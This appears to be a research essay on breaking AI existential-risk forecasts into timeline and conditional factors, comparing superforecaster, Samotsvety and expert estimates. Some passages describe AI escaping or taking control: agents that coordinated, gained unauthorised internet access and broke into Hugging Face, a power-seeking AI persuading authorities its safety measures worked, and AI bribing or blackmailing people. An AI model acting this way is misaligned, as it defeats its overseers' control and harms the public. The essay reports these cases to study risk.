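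The logarithmic attribution share no longer covers the whole risk, because the total is now a sum instead of a single product. The Shapley method still works if it includes the probability of catastrophe without B as a third component. Suppose Ben also assigns a 5% risk to futures with A alone. His total becomes 20.75%, which is 14.75 points above Ann's. Averaged over the six orders in which the three components can be changed, timelines account for 6.7 of those points and the conditional factor accounts for 8.3. The risk without B accounts for −0.2, because Ann's is slightly higher than Ben's (4.3% against 3.75%).

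### Catastrophe before growth

Residual risk can be especially large if T is transformative AI defined by economic growth, because AI could cause a catastrophe before the economy speeds up. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that growth and catastrophe would each result from AI's capabilities after some delay. The capabilities and delays may be quite different for each, so there is little reason to expect the two events to happen at the same time. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and thinks it could easily come years before faster growth.

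One of his reasons is cost. Speeding up the whole economy may require AI that is cheaper than human workers in many jobs, but a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Faster growth would also have to wait for businesses to adopt the AI, but an AI seeking power might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked.

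Other scenarios don't require an AI with goals of its own. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so it has little effect on the economy, or people might use AI for propaganda that makes the technology much harder to govern. Kokotajlo also notes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world economic growth.

He notes, as a historical precedent, that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, well before world growth accelerated sharply around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

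More recent work gives some support to the idea that danger could come first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, possibly without outsiders noticing. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much at first, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. But some threats don't depend on factories. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient.

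Chan and colleagues also describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, the agents coordinated, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that AI can escape its operators' control without any acceleration in growth. But AI may become superhuman in a few areas long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Residual risk under a growth definition could therefore be large, but its size depends on the forecaster's view of these delays.

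A definition can remove most of this residual risk by including the catastrophe itself, as the Future Fund's does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) also includes it, dividing transformative AI into an aligned case, where AI raises world growth above 30% a year, and an unaligned case, where AI causes human extinction.

Imagine a forecaster who expects growth to exceed 30% in 100 of 1,000 futures, 10 of which end in extinction caused by AI. In another 60, AI causes extinction before growth speeds up. The total risk is 7% under either definition:

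| Threshold | Timeline factor | Conditional factor | Residual risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% | 10% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Growth above 30%, or extinction | 16% | 44% | 0% | 7% |

The broader definition is easier to meet, but its conditional factor is more than four times as high because all 60 of the futures it adds are catastrophes. Its timeline factor is also partly a risk forecast, so someone who becomes more worried about extinction has to raise it even if they don't expect AI to advance any faster.

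Chow and colleagues argue that investors who expected either rapid growth or extinction would save less, which would raise real interest rates. A timeline forecast based on interest rates would therefore cover both cases, so multiplying it by a conditional factor that assumes growth has already sped up would also give a wrong result.

Broader definitions based on effects leave more to judgement. AI that disempowered everyone would clearly be transformative, but Karnofsky thought a great leap in surveillance might or might not count, depending on how it played out. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a lasting AI dictatorship, but one could count it as residual risk while the other included it in the product of the two factors.

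The date of an effect can also be ambiguous. Muehlhauser explains that when Open Philanthropy forecast transformative AI within a few decades, it meant that AI's impact would be more or less "locked in" by then, not that the full impact would have happened. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual impact may have been almost guaranteed by 1810. If developments in 2035 make faster growth inevitable but growth speeds up only in 2042, a forecaster could date transformative AI to either year. T would then count as having happened by 2040 only if the forecaster used the earlier date.

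However, a catastrophe that comes before faster growth isn't always residual risk. Suppose AI systems permanently take power in 2038 and make the economy grow ten times faster in 2042. In a forecast up to 2100, both C and T happen, so this future belongs in the product. But someone asked for the chance of catastrophe "given transformative AI" may count only catastrophes that follow the growth and so leave this one out. If they also leave it out of the residual risk because T happened, their total will be too low.

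### Group medians

As an earlier example showed, the product of a group's median factors can differ from its median risk, even if everyone uses the same T. This happens because the medians don't show which answers came from the same person.

In a deliberately extreme example, a timeline sceptic gives T a 1% chance and catastrophe given T a 90% chance. A conditional optimist gives 90% and 1%, and a third person gives 90% for both. The median for each factor is 90%, and the product of the medians is 81%. But the three people's own risk estimates are 0.9%, 0.9% and 81%, so the median risk is 0.9%. Two of the three think catastrophe very unlikely, but for opposite reasons, so each is outvoted on the factor that makes their estimate low.

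Now suppose the same six answers were divided differently among the three people. One gives 1% for both factors and the other two give 90% for both. The published medians would be the same, so readers could not use them to tell the two groups apart, but the median risk would be 81%.

Multiplying averages causes a similar error. Ann and Ben's average timeline factor for B is 55% and their average conditional factor is 17.5%, which multiply to 9.6%. If catastrophe again requires B, the average of their risk estimates is 11.5%. The product is too low because Ben's estimates of both factors are higher than Ann's. It would be too high if the person who expected B sooner thought it less dangerous.

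Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, prove that no weighted average avoids this problem in every case unless it gives all the weight to one person. They also show that the problem can cost money. In their example, a company board bets according to its members' average probabilities and averages them again after each piece of news. A stockbroker can make a guaranteed $1,000 from the board, but not from any single member.

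Averaging people's conditional probabilities can give a different result from calculating a conditional probability from their averages. The conditional factor that fits Ann and Ben's average timeline factor is 11.5% ÷ 55%, or 20.9%, rather than 17.5%, the average of their conditional factors. It is closer to Ben's 25% than to Ann's 10% because Ben gives B a much higher probability.

When individual answers are available, the simplest solution is to calculate each person's total risk, including any residual risk, and then take the median or average. If a survey publishes only the medians of the two factors, their product may be close to the median risk or very far from it. The problem is worse if the medians come from different surveys, because there may be no one who answered both questions, and the surveys may not have used the same T.

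## What happens when published timeline and risk forecasts are combined?

Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated when APS systems and AGI would each arrive, and how likely each was to lead to catastrophe. A reader can therefore multiply these published estimates in several ways to get a single figure for the risk, and the results differ almost tenfold.

### The Good Judgment forecasts

The Future Fund proposed the review of Carlsmith's report in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. The 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI specialists, gave their first forecasts separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the group could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for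 a final round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

The table compares those medians with Carlsmith's own probabilities from 2021. Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
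| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six premises are true** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters also gave median probabilities for AGI of 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. They probably used the Future Fund's definition of AGI (AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour, or an equally profound transformation), because the fund started the project and had used the same dates in its own contest.

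### Four products

The timeline factor for APS systems is 80% and the total risk from them is 1%, so the conditional factor is 1% ÷ 80%, or 1.25%. For AGI, the two factors are 40% and 6%. These four numbers can make four products:

| | Risk given APS systems (1.25%) | Risk given AGI (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| **APS systems by 2070 (80%)** | 1% | 4.8% |
| **AGI by 2070 (40%)** | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Only the 1% and the 2.4% come from multiplying a timeline forecast by a risk forecast for the same kind of AI. Someone who read that superforecasters expect advanced AI by 2070 with 80% probability, and that they see a 6% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, would calculate 4.8%, but those two forecasts define advanced AI differently. Multiplying the other timeline forecast by the other risk forecast also mixes definitions, and gives 0.5%.

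The highest product is 9.6 times the lowest. The two matched products differ by a factor of 2.4, and each mismatch doubles the ratio because the superforecasters think APS systems are twice as likely as AGI by 2070 (2.4 × 2 × 2 = 9.6). On a logarithmic scale, the mismatches account for 61% of the spread, and the difference between the matched products accounts for 39%.

That last 39% reflects differences in what the two estimates cover. The 1% covers catastrophes by 2070, whereas the 2.4% covers catastrophes by 2200. AGI that arrived in 2068 would have two years to cause a catastrophe that counts towards the 1% and more than 130 years to cause one that counts towards the 2.4%. Carlsmith's six premises also describe one route to catastrophe, while the AGI question includes any route that involves losing control of AGI. But the 2.4% leaves out catastrophes caused by APS systems in futures without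 AGI by 2070.

Good Judgment's figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the longer period and how much from the broader outcome. Hadshar reports that the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 3% chance by 2200. If the extra time had a similar effect on Good Judgment's forecasters, it could explain the whole 2.4-fold difference. This is only a rough guide, because the XPT periods end in 2100 and 2200, while those in Good Judgment's two questions end in 2070 and 2200.

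### The gap between 80% and 40%

Carlsmith leaves open whether the different definitions justify the gap between the forecasts of 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI, although in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he deliberately set the APS threshold below AGI.

To hold both views consistently, a person must believe that at least half of the futures with APS systems by 2070 have no AGI by then. Someone might believe this if they expect AI to become excellent at hacking, persuasion and military strategy while robots remain expensive or clumsy. Someone who thinks APS systems would soon automate AI research would find it harder to believe, since that would probably bring AGI within a few years.

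Part of the gap may also come from how the two questions were presented. The reviewers read a long report about APS systems before forecasting them, whereas AGI came up in a supplementary question. Other superforecasters joined later, so the two medians may not come from the same people.

### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Carlsmith's risk estimate of 5% is five times the superforecasters' 1%. If T is the arrival of APS systems for both, timelines explain −13% of this gap (log(65% ÷ 80%) ÷ log(5% ÷ 1%)). The share is negative because the superforecasters think APS systems are more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith does, which alone would make their risk estimate higher than his. Carlsmith's conditional factor is 7.7%, about six times theirs, and this difference explains the other 113%.

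If a reader compares Carlsmith's 65% with the superforecasters' 40% for AGI, timelines seem to explain 30% of the gap (log(65% ÷ 40%) ÷ log 5). The superforecasters then look like moderate timeline sceptics, even though they were more confident than Carlsmith that the AI he was worried about would arrive. This mistake is easy to make because "AGI" is the term most people know.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 5.1%, and multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a much larger gap than the one between 5% and 1%. The disempowerment premise accounts for 65% of the gap between the two products, the trillion-dollar damage premise for 30%, and the last premise for 27%. The first three premises together account for −22%, because the superforecasters' medians are higher than Carlsmith's probabilities on all three.

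The probabilities of the first four premises, which end with AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, multiply to similar figures for Carlsmith (13.5%) and the superforecasters (10.4%). They disagree mainly about whether people would regain control after such a disaster. They also disagree about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, so evidence about AI progress is unlikely to settle it.

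Carlsmith's 5% was already out of date when the superforecasters began. In May 2022, he said his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't publish new probabilities for the premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070, timelines would explain less than 10% of the gap. His timeline factor would be only 1.25 times the superforecasters' 80%, while his risk estimate would be more than ten times theirs.

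His original 5% was also uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, such as power-seeking by systems that don't meet the APS definition. His estimate would also be higher for a later date, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist. The attribution shares are calculated exactly, but from imprecise published figures.

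### Premise medians that don't multiply to the total

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together. In the September 2022 reviews, the product of the medians was instead higher than the median overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

A median can still summarize the answers to one question well. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. That finding applies to medians on single questions, not to products of medians.

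Individual reviews differ greatly in ways these medians don't show. Two reviewers each gave a total risk of 0.1%, but one put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 5% and the other at 90%. Their conditional factors were therefore about 2% and 0.1%, respectively. If APS systems became possible tomorrow, the first reviewer's estimate of total risk would rise about twentyfold, while the second's would hardly change.

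Some reviewers' own answers were also inconsistent. An AI specialist gave a 15% probability that all six premises were true, but this reviewer's probabilities for the separate premises multiply to 0.4%, and the first five multiply to 4.1%. The reviewer may have included catastrophes that happen in some other way, or may have estimated a premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises were true.

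Carlsmith had warned that splitting an argument into many steps can push estimates down, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true and may avoid probabilities close to 100%. The questionnaire therefore asked reviewers whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the risk directly. Carlsmith also pointed out that using few premises can have the opposite effect, by hiding how many things must go wrong.

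These inconsistencies affect the conditional factor that readers infer. The factor is 1.25% if they use the 1% total, but about 0.26% if they use the 0.2% product. Multiplying the lower factor by the 40% for AGI gives a risk of about 0.1%, a tenth of the superforecasters' direct estimate for APS systems.

### Samotsvety's two definitions

The forecasting group Samotsvety published its timelines and its risk estimates a few months apart and used a different threshold for each. In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask the AI and human contestants try to prove that they are human. The AI has to compete with someone who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of people and can consult experts. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the contestants. On average, eight forecasters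 gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

The group's 2022 risk forecast was about APS systems rather than AGI. It gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happened before APS systems arrived. The 25% already includes the possibility that APS systems won't arrive by 2100. Treating it as the risk if AGI arrives, and multiplying it by the 81% chance of AGI by 2100, would give 20% but count doubts about timelines twice.

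Dividing one forecast by the other can also mislead when they define advanced AI differently. If 81% were also the chance of APS systems by 2100, the conditional probability would be 25% ÷ 81%, or 31%. If APS systems had a 95% chance, it would be 26%. Samotsvety published no group forecast for the arrival of APS systems, so nobody can calculate the right figure.

A Turing test is also a poor proxy for dangerous AI. A reader of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* pointed out in a comment that judges might still identify an AI long after it could take over the world. Conversely, an AI could pass the test and pose little danger because it had no goals of its own, was properly aligned or was too weak to overpower humanity. Samotsvety acknowledged some of these problems and told its forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit". This avoids silly edge cases but leaves each forecaster to interpret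 the definition.

The forecasts also differ in their conditions. The 25% forecast excludes catastrophes that occur before APS systems, while the 81% forecast includes the possibility that a catastrophe prevents AGI. Two of the eight forecasters thought AGI had only an 80–90% chance of ever arriving, because humanity might suffer some other catastrophe first.

The change of definition also makes it hard to tell how much Samotsvety changed its mind about timelines. In 2022, it used the Future Fund's definition and gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. By January 2023, the average date for a 50% chance was 2041. Samotsvety attributed the change to further thought, year-by-year analysis of AI progress and experience with the newest systems. It didn't mention the new definition, although passing a conversation test, as that definition requires, may well be easier than replacing human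 workers at $25 an hour, as the old one did.

The Samotsvety and XPT forecasts are also hard to compare because they cover different catastrophes. In a discussion below *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader asked why Samotsvety gave 25% when the XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13%. The 2.13% is the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A takeover that left most people alive would count only for Samotsvety, and a terrorist attack that used AI to kill a billion people would count only for the XPT.

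The XPT side replied that the gap is large enough to suggest a real disagreement, but that its size is hard to work out. They gave the XPT's larger sample and its incentives as reasons to trust the lower figure. They also guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and knew more about the technology.

### Do the XPT's risk forecasts fit together?

The XPT's follow-up survey comes closest to a fair test, because the same 78 superforecasters gave both timelines and conditional risks using the same definitions of AGI and of transformative AI (TAI, here meaning 15% growth).

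The headline figure of 0.38% for AI causing extinction by 2100 comes from all 88 people whom the tournament counted as superforecasters on that question. Hadshar therefore also gives the tournament forecasts of only those who answered the survey. Their median was 0.225%, and the AI experts' was 2%. The table uses the timeline factors in Hadshar's companion report, and the residual risk is the relevant total minus the product of the two factors.

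| Group and threshold by 2070 | Timeline factor | Extinction by 2100, given the threshold | Product | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.095% |
| Superforecasters, TAI | 3.8% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, AGI | 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| AI experts, TAI | 15% | 3% | 0.45% | 1.55% |

The products are all lower than the totals, so the forecasts pass the basic test. For the superforecasters' AGI forecast, the residual is 0.095%. Dividing it by the 87% probability that AGI does not arrive by 2070 gives a risk of about 0.11% in that case, which is plausible because AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100. If the headline 0.38% is used as the total, the residual would be 0.25% and the risk without AGI by 2070 would be about 0.29%, which is also plausible.

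However, this is a weak test because any product below the total would pass. Choosing a different group can also make the forecasts look inconsistent. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, which is less than the 0.13% product. They didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because the factors in the product are medians for a larger group.

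The threshold again changes how much of the risk the product covers. The product for TAI, 0.04%, leaves out about five-sixths of the superforecasters' total, so it would be a very poor estimate of the extinction risk they see from AI.

If every future with TAI by 2070 also has AGI by then, the AI experts' answers imply a 15% risk of extinction in futures with AGI but no TAI, compared with 3% in futures with TAI, where economic growth speeds up. Out of 1,000 futures, the experts would expect 200 with AGI, 12 of which end in extinction, and 150 with TAI, 4.5 of which end in extinction. That leaves 7.5 extinctions in the 50 futures with AGI but no TAI. The experts may have thought that AI could kill everyone before the economy had time to grow, as Kokotajlo's argument suggests. But only 23 AI experts answered, and the difference may be due to the small sample and the use of medians.

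### Two questions about extinction

The survey's conditional questions were also worded differently from the tournament's. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070, without saying that AI had to be the cause.

Superforecasters' estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% between these questions, and Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI or TAI more than quadruples their estimate of extinction risk. That is right if they had AI in mind both times. But if they took the survey question literally, their 1% includes extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 1% chance of extinction from *all* causes by 2100 without assuming AGI, so on the literal reading, the arrival of AGI would not visibly increase their total risk.

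Most respondents probably thought mainly of AI, since the question began with AGI. The estimate tripled to 3% when the date moved from 2100 to 2200, but this doesn't show which causes they had in mind, because a later date gives every cause more time to act.

Multiplying the 13% chance of AGI by the 3% risk by 2200 gives 0.39%, almost exactly the headline 0.38% risk by 2100. The match is a coincidence, since the 0.39% covers an extra century, but it makes the forecasts appear to fit with no residual risk. Using the tournament's "advanced AI" in place of AGI produces a more obvious error. Superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, so multiplying by the 1% risk given AGI yields at least 0.5%, more than their total AI extinction risk by 2100.

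### Three groups and one kind of AGI

The published figures allow one fairer comparison. Samotsvety's 2022 survey, the XPT's follow-up survey and probably Good Judgment's AGI questions all used AGI in the Future Fund's broad sense, and all three asked about the consequences if AGI arrived by 2070. Samotsvety gave no probability of AGI by 2070, but linear interpolation between its figures for 2042 and 2100 gives about 52%.

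| Forecasters | AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | About 52% | 38% | About 20% |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | 40% | 6% | 2.4% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022–23 | 13% | 3% | 0.39% |

Differences in timelines explain only about 12% of the gap between Samotsvety and Good Judgment, but about 62% of the gap between Good Judgment and the XPT. Both of the latter groups consisted of superforecasters, but some of the gap between them may reflect the few months of AI progress between the surveys, or the different people who took part.

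The forecasts still cover different outcomes. Samotsvety's question covered any existential catastrophe from AI and, as published, had no end date. Good Judgment's question covered extinction or drastically curtailed potential by 2200 through loss of control, while the XPT's question covered only extinction by 2200. If the XPT had also included curtailed potential, its conditional factor would probably have been higher, and timelines would then explain even more of the gap between the XPT and Good Judgment.

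## Do AI risk sceptics doubt the timelines or the danger?

Most of the comparisons so far combine answers from separate surveys. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, offers a better test of what sceptics doubt, because the same 22 people answered questions about one catastrophe and several levels of AI. In April and May 2023, they spent eight weeks in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

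The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the XPT, each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the study can't show how common either view is.

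Participants debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their risk estimates, and nearly all of these were about events before 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining 167-fold gap.

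### Powerful AI by 2100

Near the end of the project, participants answered a survey about "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed. The median forecast for its arrival by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants.

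With this threshold, timelines explain almost none of the gap, so the sceptics count as conditional optimists. Ignoring residual risk, their conditional factor is 0.12% ÷ 90%, or 0.13%, and the concerned group's is 20% ÷ 88%, or 23%. The attribution share of timelines is −0.4%, which is negative because the sceptics were slightly more confident that powerful AI would arrive.

Nobody asked the participants directly how dangerous powerful AI would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public data package, contains their conditional forecasts on the cruxes, but powerful AI wasn't one of the cruxes. Their other forecasts still support a fairly safe inference, because someone who gives powerful AI a 90% chance and catastrophe a 0.12% chance can't consistently put the risk given powerful AI above about 0.13%.

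The result would change only a little if the definition also required companies or governments to use the AI. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because it cost too much or because people agreed not to use it. The median in the concerned group was 4%. Subtracting these figures from each group's median forecast for powerful AI by 2100 leaves about a 70% chance of powerful AI in wide use for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned group. Timelines would then explain about 4% of the gap. This estimate is rough because both subtractions use medians.

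The sceptics didn't generally dismiss near-term progress either. They gave higher probabilities than the concerned group on a question about AI coding by 2030 (70% against 65%) and on one about AI solving novel mathematical problems (20% against 10%). They were more doubtful about robotics, and about AI that writes better AI software without being asked.

### When AI becomes the main force in the world

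Participants in the same survey estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this definition, AI's power over humans would have to match the power humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

Timelines may explain less than they seem to, because a median year gives only an upper or lower bound on the probability by 2100. If participants named the year by which they thought displacement more likely than not, an answer of 2450 means a chance of at most 50% by 2100. A sceptic who thought displacement 45% likely by then and one who thought it 1% likely could both give that answer. Likewise, an answer of 2045 means a chance of anywhere from 50% to 100% by 2100.

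Calculating an attribution share therefore requires made-up numbers. Suppose the concerned group's timeline factor is 80%, so its conditional factor is 25%. The table shows three possibilities for the sceptics, again ignoring residual risk. Its figures are illustrative, but the factors in each row must multiply to the sceptics' 0.12%.

| Sceptics' timeline factor | Sceptics' conditional factor | Share of the gap due to timelines |
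|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 2% | 6% | 72% |

The sceptics' answer of 2450 fits all three rows. If both groups gave probabilities close to 50%, timelines would explain almost nothing, even with this threshold.

Ignoring residual risk is also less reasonable here. The sceptics' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.03% from people deliberately using AI to cause it, 0.02% from AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% from AI causing it by accident. Someone could use AI to make a terrible weapon while humans were still the main force in the world, so perhaps half of the sceptics' small risk doesn't depend on displacement. The concerned group's corresponding medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, so most of their risk came from AI intentionally killing everyone. Such an AI would presumably have displaced humans first.

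### Economic growth as a threshold

In the XPT's follow-up survey, participants gave both factors directly for one other threshold, 15% growth in world output in some year before 2070. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the last row of this table from each participant's other answers.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if that happens | 26% | 0.5% |
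| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if it doesn't | 19.75% | 0.10% |

Every concerned participant thought such growth more likely than any sceptic did. Yet this large disagreement explains little of the gap in risk. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's 43% and kept their other views, their risk would rise from about 0.11% to 0.27%. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2%, its risk would fall from about 22% to 20%. (These sums combine medians, so they are approximate.)

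Rosenberg and colleagues also invented an example of two people whose disagreement is almost entirely about timelines. Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%, but both see a 60% chance of doom if it arrives. Bob's risk estimate is about 1%, and adopting Alice's timeline would raise it to 59%. The real sceptics were very different from Bob in their views on growth.

This doesn't rule out timeline scepticism about more dangerous AI, because participants disagreed about whether rapid growth would be a bad sign. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. The concerned group was also divided. One member, identified as Vincent, put the risk at 60% with the growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has much in common with AI that can destroy the world. Another, Stella, put it at 1%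 with the growth and 20% without. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took the growth as evidence that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

### Sorting the sceptics' reasons

The sceptics had several reasons for expecting powerful AI this century but no catastrophe. The definition of advanced AI often determines whether each reason lowers the probability that such AI arrives this century or the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive.

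| Sceptics' reason | If T is powerful AI | If T is displacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lack physical capabilities | Conditional | Mostly timeline |
| A long tail of tasks will still need humans | Conditional | Timeline |
| Deployment and social change are slow | Conditional | Mostly timeline |
| People will keep AI under control | Conditional | Timeline, if AI never becomes dominant |
| AI will have no reason to kill everyone | Conditional | Conditional |
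| Killing everyone is hard | Conditional | Conditional |

In the middle column, every reason is conditional because powerful AI needs only cognitive abilities, can fail in up to 5% of domains and doesn't have to be widely used.

The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, and thought AI would need physical abilities to gain power over resources. This could delay displacement by decades without delaying powerful AI. A concerned participant replied that AI could act through computer systems, or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it.

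The sceptics must have thought that more was missing than robots. One crux was whether an AI system would assemble a complicated model car by 2030, and nine of the 11 sceptics said that this wouldn't change their risk estimates. Flint, a sceptic, gave it a 75% chance and put the risk at 1.1% either way. Assembling one model car is a long way from having capable robots everywhere, though.

The sceptics argued that even if AI does 95% of cognitive tasks better than people, the rest may include important ones that it can't do for a long time. They compared this to self-driving cars, which handled ordinary driving long before they could cope with everything on the road. Some also expected AI to run short of useful training data. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do.

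Several sceptics thought people underestimate how long it takes to adopt a new technology. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He said it would take time to build AGI or superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to kill everyone. Only the first delay affects when advanced AI arrives, but all three make a catastrophe by 2100 less likely.

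Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard because humans are adaptable and live in remote places. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can only be reached by air or sea. Another sceptic noted that if only the subsistence farmers of Papua New Guinea survived, more than 7 million people would remain.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32%. The gap between the groups therefore shrinks from 167-fold to 32-fold, or by about a third on a logarithmic scale, when the forecast doesn't depend on whether the last survivors die. The sceptics must have had other reasons for thinking that AI wouldn't kill even most people.

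One doubt was whether AI would have a motive to kill everyone. Gus estimated a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, and put the total risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. If the catastrophe requires such an AI, the other conditions have a combined probability of about 3% (0.5% ÷ 15%). They include the AI arriving by 2100, having the means to kill everyone, and overcoming human resistance. Gus evidently doubted much more than AI's motives, but the 3% doesn't separate doubts about whether AI would arrive in time from doubts about whether it would succeed.

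### Asking a sceptic directly

On one video call, the moderator asked Blake, a sceptic who estimated the risk at about 0.1%, whether Blake doubted that AI powerful enough to cause extinction would arrive in time, or expected it to arrive but take much longer to kill everyone. Blake answered, "Either/or. I don't rule either out." Wesley, a concerned participant, then suggested that they mostly disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Blake called it "a mix" and wasn't sure where one part ended and the other began.

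In a separate forum discussion, Blake thought people would probably build AI capable of developing extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years. When asked whether the main doubt was about AI's means or its intent, Blake gave both roughly equal weight and said humanity's ability and will to control AI mattered at least as much.

Wesley couldn't see how these views led to a risk of one in a thousand. "Probably not" suggests a timeline factor below 50%. If it were 30%, say, the conditional factor would have to be about 0.3% to give a risk of 0.1%. On those numbers, Blake's doubts about timelines would account for only a small part of the low estimate. But Blake didn't give a number for "probably not" and wasn't reasoning by multiplying two factors. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of room for outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why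 nearly all of those should turn out well for humans.

### Is the right threshold AI that could cause the catastrophe?

A defender of the sceptics could say that powerful AI is the wrong threshold, because AI that does nearly all cognitive work better than people may still be far too weak to defeat humanity. The sceptics' low conditional factor would then reflect the weakness of the AI, and they might be as worried as anyone about a system that could cause an existential catastrophe. On this view, T should be the arrival of that system.

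Some of the evidence supports this. Rosenberg and colleagues think timelines for AI that surpasses humans in all relevant domains are an important source of the disagreement. The concerned group generally expected such AI soon after human-level AI, because they thought AI would speed up AI research. Kim, a sceptic, replied that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing an explosion, as when trucks deliver parts for more trucks. Dean added that data centres and chip factories take years to build. This is a disagreement about AI progress, but if T is powerful AI, it is counted in the conditional factor, like the middle step in the example of Ann and Ben.

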